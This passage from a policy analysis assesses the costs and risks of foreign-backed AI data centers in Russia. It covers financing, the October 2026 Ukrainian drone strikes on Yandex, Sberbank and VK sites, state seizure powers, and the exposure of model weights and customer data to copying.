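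Interest matters more than electricity. On $3.5 billion of chips, each percentage point of interest costs $35 million a year, the same as adding 4 cents to the price of every kilowatt-hour. A company that borrowed the whole sum in Russia at 14% would pay $490 million in interest in the first year, compared with $210 million if it borrowed abroad at 6%. The $280 million difference is nearly seven times the best-case saving from Russian power. The real gap is smaller, because part of the difference reflects Russian inflation, which the central bank puts at an underlying 5 to 6%. But a Russian borrower would owe rubles for chips priced in dollars, and those chips lose value quickly whatever happens to Russian prices.

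The government is looking for ways around this. Shadaev's ministry is to work out support for data centers by the end of the year, including subsidized loans. Putin has suggested public-private partnerships, and Dmitriev has suggested using pension money. All of these would move the cost to Russian taxpayers or savers, who are already paying for a war. Data centers also compete for money with the power stations they need. Vitaly Sergeychuk, a VTB board member, estimated that as data centers grow, Russia would have to finance 6 trillion rubles (about $73 billion) of new generating capacity to avoid a power shortage by 2030.

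Foreign investors, such as the Middle Eastern and Asian partners Dmitriev has mentioned, could borrow more cheaply at home, but they would want a higher return for investing in Russia, which could cancel much of the benefit. A rental would require the least Russian money, since the Russian side would fund only the building and its power and cooling systems. On Huang's figures, those would cost roughly $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for 100 megawatts, which is still around half of what Russia is spending on all 42 data centers.

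## Whether a site in Russia would be safe from attack and seizure

Between 8 and 18 October 2026, about six weeks before Dmitriev promoted joint data centers at AI Journey, Ukrainian drones hit five data centers in Russia. A foreign owner would also risk seizure by the Russian state, which has given itself the power to take over sites that owners fail to protect or repair.

### The strikes of October 2026

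Russia had struck Ukrainian data centers first. The strikes were systematic from the autumn of 2025 and intensified in September 2026, according to Lupa.cz's *Ruský Yandex hlásí po útoku ukrajinských dronů na jeho datacentrum výpadky služeb*. According to CNews, Moscow claimed that its targets, including the Kyiv companies De Novo and New-Telco, served the Ukrainian army or intelligence services. One attack cut off internet access for about 100,000 households in the Kyiv region, according to Infobae (2026). On 8 October, after the first Ukrainian strike, Zelensky said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion." He did not explicitly claim the attack, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

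That first strike set fire to a Yandex data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut it down. A zone of Yandex Cloud, which rents out computing power, went offline. Users had trouble with the websites of Russian Railways, several news outlets and the property portal Cian, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. The building stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that Britain has sanctioned for its role in Russia's defense industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reported that it was unclear whether Ukraine was targeting the plant, the data center or both.

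The next night, drones disabled several modules of Yandex's data center in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow. On 11 October, drones shut down a third Yandex site, in Vladimir, east of the capital. According to Free Press Journal, that strike disrupted more than 80 services, including the Alice assistant and the interface customers use to access Yandex's AI models, and problems spread to banking apps and supermarket chains. The strike also damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city. Drones attacked the Vladimir site again five days later.

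Yandex has not published a full account of the damage. The usual estimate for repairs is up to six months. It comes from an unnamed source cited by Kommersant and, according to Mediasat (2026), depends on there being no new attacks. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) said that restoring the infrastructure could take months or years.

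Accounts also differ on whether Yandex's three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, were damaged. Yandex says that they were not and that it has moved them, according to Stolyarov's *Russia's Yandex says nearly 3% of cloud customer data lost after attacks*. Cotidianul reported that observers quoted by the Associated Press thought the fires had probably damaged advanced chips, but these observers were judging from outside, and satellite images reveal little about the condition of processors.

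On 14 October drones hit the data center that Sberbank is completing in Balakovo. The project, worth 30 billion rubles (about $360 million), is due to be finished in 2027. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally, but gave no estimate of damage or repair time. The data center is close to a large nuclear plant, which makes it the kind of site Dmitriev recommends.

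The fifth target was a data center outside St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. Its owner, VK, said on 18 October that services were running as usual. Fire Point, which made the drones, claimed serious damage. Network connectivity fell to 56% of normal and users filed thousands of complaints, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026). But Cybernews' *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg* notes that drones had also hit a nearby substation, which could explain some of the disruption. A satellite image posted online seems to show a broken roof and traces of fire. Jauns.lv's *Datu centram "VKontakte" netālu no Sanktpēterburgas nodarīti kritiski postījumi* (2026) claims, based on that image, that the whole complex can no longer operate. VK has not confirmed this or given a repair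 time.

Five days later, drones attacked a Russian tax service data center in Gorodets, east of Moscow. The regional governor admitted damage to "an infrastructure facility", according to HotNews.ro's *Două lovituri majore în Rusia peste noapte* (2026). There seem to have been no reports of further successful strikes on data centers in Russia since then, but Russian drones hit one in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on the night of 2 December.

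By then Yandex had restored 99.99% of the files on its consumer storage service, Vedomosti reported. But business customers who had made no backups in Yandex's cloud have permanently lost data, amounting to 2.84% of everything stored there. Repairs to the buildings could last until April 2027 if the six-month estimate is right.

Kommersant estimated Yandex's lost capacity at about 115 megawatts. That is probably too high, because it equals the full capacity of all three sites, and part of the Kaluga site kept running. Even so, the strikes took out roughly as much capacity as Russia's commercial operators had expected to add in all of 2026.

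### What an investor could lose

A 100-megawatt data center is hard to hide. It needs a large substation and rows of cooling equipment, and construction takes long enough for satellites to photograph every stage. Yandex blurred its sites on its own maps, but it had already advertised the size of the one in Kaluga, and the national grid operator had announced that site's connection to the grid.

Owners can protect data by keeping copies in many buildings. Cotidianul reported that Yandex had rehearsed losing one data center, but not three in four days. Yandex is now spreading its cloud across more locations and has kept the newest one secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Using many sites works less well for training a large model, because the chips constantly exchange results and work best close together. A joint data center for training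 would therefore put billions of dollars of equipment in one place.

The possible losses are large compared with the savings on power. At the prices used earlier, a 100-megawatt site holds $3.5 billion of chips, and cheap Russian power saves at most $41 million a year. The expected loss from even a 1.2% annual chance of losing all the chips would cancel that saving. Drones seldom destroy a whole site, but damage that took six months to repair would waste about $350 million of the chips' useful life, or more than eight years of savings on power, even if every chip survived.

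Ordinary property insurance excludes war damage, so the owner would need separate war cover, and any insurer would look closely at what happened in October. A foreign tenant in a Russian-owned building might also have no claim on its landlord. 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes* reports that immediately after the second strike, Yandex changed its user agreement so that it isn't liable for outages caused by drones or shelling.

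Russian officials disagree about who should pay for protection. After the Sasovo strike, Alexei Zhuravlev, deputy chairman of the defense committee in Russia's lower house, said that owners should defend their own data centers, according to Fakti.bg's *Yandex data center in Kaluga hit by drone strike*. The digital ministry, by contrast, has drawn up a list of communications sites to protect together with the defense ministry. It has also proposed building data centers underground with camouflage and drone defenses, which would presumably make them slower and more expensive to build. The ministry also wants to let Yandex and VK pay their 2027 profit tax and social contributions a year late, a source told Interfax, in *VK и "Яндекс" после атак на ЦОДы могут получить отсрочку*. The companies would still owe the full amount and have to pay for repairs themselves.

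### Whether distance would help

All the data centers in Russia that Ukraine hit in October are in the European part of the country. The one in Vladimir is about 500 kilometers from the border, but Ukrainian drones can fly much farther. On 16 October they attacked a gas condensate plant at Surgut, in western Siberia, about 2,400 kilometers away, Glavred reported.

The Urals, where spare electricity looks most dependable, are well within Ukraine's range. Irkutsk, in Eastern Siberia, is much farther away, but its power supply is less certain, and Ukraine has struck even there. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and hit a base in the Irkutsk region, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The same operation struck a base in the Arctic region of Murmansk, where the Kola nuclear plant has spare power.

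Distance still reduces the risk. A drone that flies for many hours gives air defenses more chances to shoot it down and has to carry more fuel and less explosive. The truck operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and Ukraine would be unlikely to repeat it for a data center while it still had bombers to hit. Eastern Siberia would therefore be the better choice for an investor determined to build during the war, provided that someone can guarantee the electricity.

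A ceasefire would protect a site in Russia far more than distance from Ukraine would. The night before Dmitriev made his remarks, air defenses shot down 45 drones over the region around St. Petersburg, according to its governor. Residents reported explosions in Vsevolozhsk, the main town of the district where VK's data center stands.

### Whether an American or Chinese owner would deter Ukraine

Ukraine has good reasons not to destroy American property, because it depends on American intelligence, weapons and satellite links. American pressure can evidently stop Ukrainian attacks for a while. In October, Washington slowed Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network, and Ukrainian units had to cancel their attacks on Russia for three days, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Ukraine also stopped hitting Russian refineries for two weeks, reportedly because Trump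 demanded it, but resumed at the end of the month, according to RMF24's *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan*.

The closest precedent is less reassuring. Chevron and Exxon own shares in the Caspian Pipeline Consortium, which carries Kazakh oil across southern Russia to the Black Sea. Ukrainian drones hit one of its pumping stations in February 2025 and wrecked one of its offshore moorings that November. The American stake did not prevent these attacks, but it was only a minority stake, and Ukraine might take more care to avoid hitting a wholly American building.

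In 2026 Iranian forces hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*. Iran was retaliating against American bombing, so American ownership may have made those sites more attractive targets. Ukraine is in almost the opposite position, because the United States has supported it against Russia.

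Chinese ownership would probably deter Kyiv less than American ownership would. Ukrainian drone makers need Chinese parts, which gives Beijing some leverage, but Zelensky has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of helping the Russian army. A data center with both American and Chinese owners would have the most protection, as long as it did no military work. Moscow has justified its strikes by claiming that Ukrainian data centers process intelligence, and Kyiv could use the same argument. Even if Ukraine spared the building, it might attack the substation that supplied the power.

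### How Russia could take the building

Russia has taken control of many foreign companies' assets since 2022. Two cases are particularly relevant to a data center.

Exxon held 30% of Sakhalin-1, an oil and gas project in the Russian Far East, and announced in March 2022 that it would leave. That October, Putin moved the project to a new Russian operator. Exxon, which had already written off more than $4 billion on the project, said Moscow had "unilaterally terminated" its interests.

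Fortum, a Finnish power company, owned power stations in the Urals and western Siberia. In April 2023 Putin put its Russian business under the "temporary" management of Rosimushchestvo, the federal property agency. His decree presented this as a response to hostile acts by the United States and its allies, so Fortum lost control because of a quarrel between governments. The new managers replaced the Russian business's chief executive, and Fortum wrote off the remaining €1.7 billion book value of its Russian assets.

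Both companies had already decided to leave, and many Western firms that stayed still own their Russian businesses. A data center investor on good terms with the Kremlin might therefore be left alone for years, but it could have trouble when it wanted to leave. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its last Russian assets in 2024 at a discount of at least 50%, which Russia required of sellers from countries it calls unfriendly. Later that year the government raised the minimum to 60%.

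Since August 2026 Russia has also had a legal basis for seizures that suits data centers unusually well. Putin's Decree No. 604 lets the government take temporary control of critical sites whose owners fail to guard them against drones or are slow to repair them. The decree covers communications facilities and anything else the authorities consider particularly important, and it sets no time limit, according to The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026). The temporary manager, again Rosimushchestvo by default, has all the owner's powers except the right to dispose of the property. *Russia to seize assets of companies attacked by drones* (Zhukov, 2026) reports that First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the measure was not nationalization and the government did not plan to use it widely.

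The repair clause could give Russia grounds to seize a building from an American owner. After a strike, the owner would need an American export license for replacement chips. If the US government took six months to decide, or refused, the owner would be late with its repairs, and Russia could then take the building.

The state can also demand part of a data center's capacity without seizing the site. Under a decree of 2 November, private data centers must reserve 10% of their capacity for government information systems and hand it over within 24 hours of a request. The state pays for it but caps the price, according to TechRadar's *Russian private data center facilities face strict new rules following Putin orders* (2026). In a data center with 100,000 chips, the reserve would be 10,000 chips, more than Sberbank reportedly managed to obtain in three years. The US Commerce Department would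 be very unlikely to license chips for the Russian state, so an American owner might have to break either Russian or American rules.

Moscow has offered returning investors some guarantees. In July 2025 Putin created special accounts from which foreigners who make new investments can withdraw their money freely, but these are meant mainly for buyers of securities and wouldn't protect a physical asset such as a data center. A decree that August opened a way for foreign shareholders to return to Sakhalin-1, but it mostly set conditions, including that they supply equipment and work to get sanctions lifted. Putin can also cancel these measures by issuing new decrees.

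An American investor would have little legal protection outside Russia. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992, but Russia never ratified it. A contract could provide for arbitration abroad, but a 2020 Russian law lets sanctioned Russian parties, including Dmitriev's fund, take such disputes to Russian courts instead. Chinese investors are better protected because China's investment treaty with Russia has been in force since 2009, and seizing their assets would put at risk Russia's trade with its biggest partner.

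### Who could copy the data and the models

Seizing a building is at least a public act. Copying what is inside could happen without the owner ever knowing.

A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model and retrain it to drop its safeguards. The owner can't make the weights secret again, so for a company that has spent billions on research, their theft could cost more than losing the building that houses them.

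Encryption helps, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Newer processors can do this inside a protected area that even the data center's staff can't read, and can prove to a distant owner that nobody has altered the software. Those protections work best against attackers who break in over a network. In 2025 academic researchers defeated several of them on server processors by attaching cheap devices to the memory. A host state would have plenty of time to do the same, and could also recruit or threaten the staff. Russian law already lets the security service, the FSB, demand decryption keys from internet services.

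A foreign company could keep its keys abroad and, if Russia seized the building, erase the weights remotely with a "button" much like the one Putin fears. This would protect the model if Russia seized it openly, but not if someone had already copied it in secret. Customers' data is exposed in the same way, so a foreign bank or hospital would have to assume that the FSB could read whatever it processed in Russia.

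### What could run there with the least risk

The safest uses involve nothing secret and can stop without much harm.

| Use of a site in Russia | If drones stop it | If the state searches or seizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing on public data, such as climate models | Work waits, and little is lost if researchers keep copies elsewhere | The chips are at risk, but there is little to steal |
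| Running open-weight models for Russian users | Service stops unless there is a backup site | Anyone can already download the models, but users' questions are exposed |
| Training a model whose weights the partners plan to publish | They restart from the last saved copy | Russia gets the weights early |
| Storing or processing foreign customers' data | Customers lose access, and perhaps data | The data is exposed |
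| Training or running an American company's best closed model | A delay costs a great deal | The company could lose its most valuable secret |

Older chips would suit the first two uses, and their owner would lose less if the site were attacked or seized. But a partner that used Russian power to train its most advanced models would take the worst risk in the table to cut its costs only slightly.

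Russian companies' demand for data center space in Kazakhstan has risen sharply since the strikes, and some firms have begun to move, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, which cites Kommersant. Most want a backup and don't plan to leave Russia. The Russian government has also considered putting AI data centers in Kazakhstan and Belarus, the Russian outlet RBC reported. A joint project in Kazakhstan would differ from what Dmitriev has been proposing, but it would avoid Decree No. 604 and most of the danger from drones, and it could perhaps still buy some Russian electricity.
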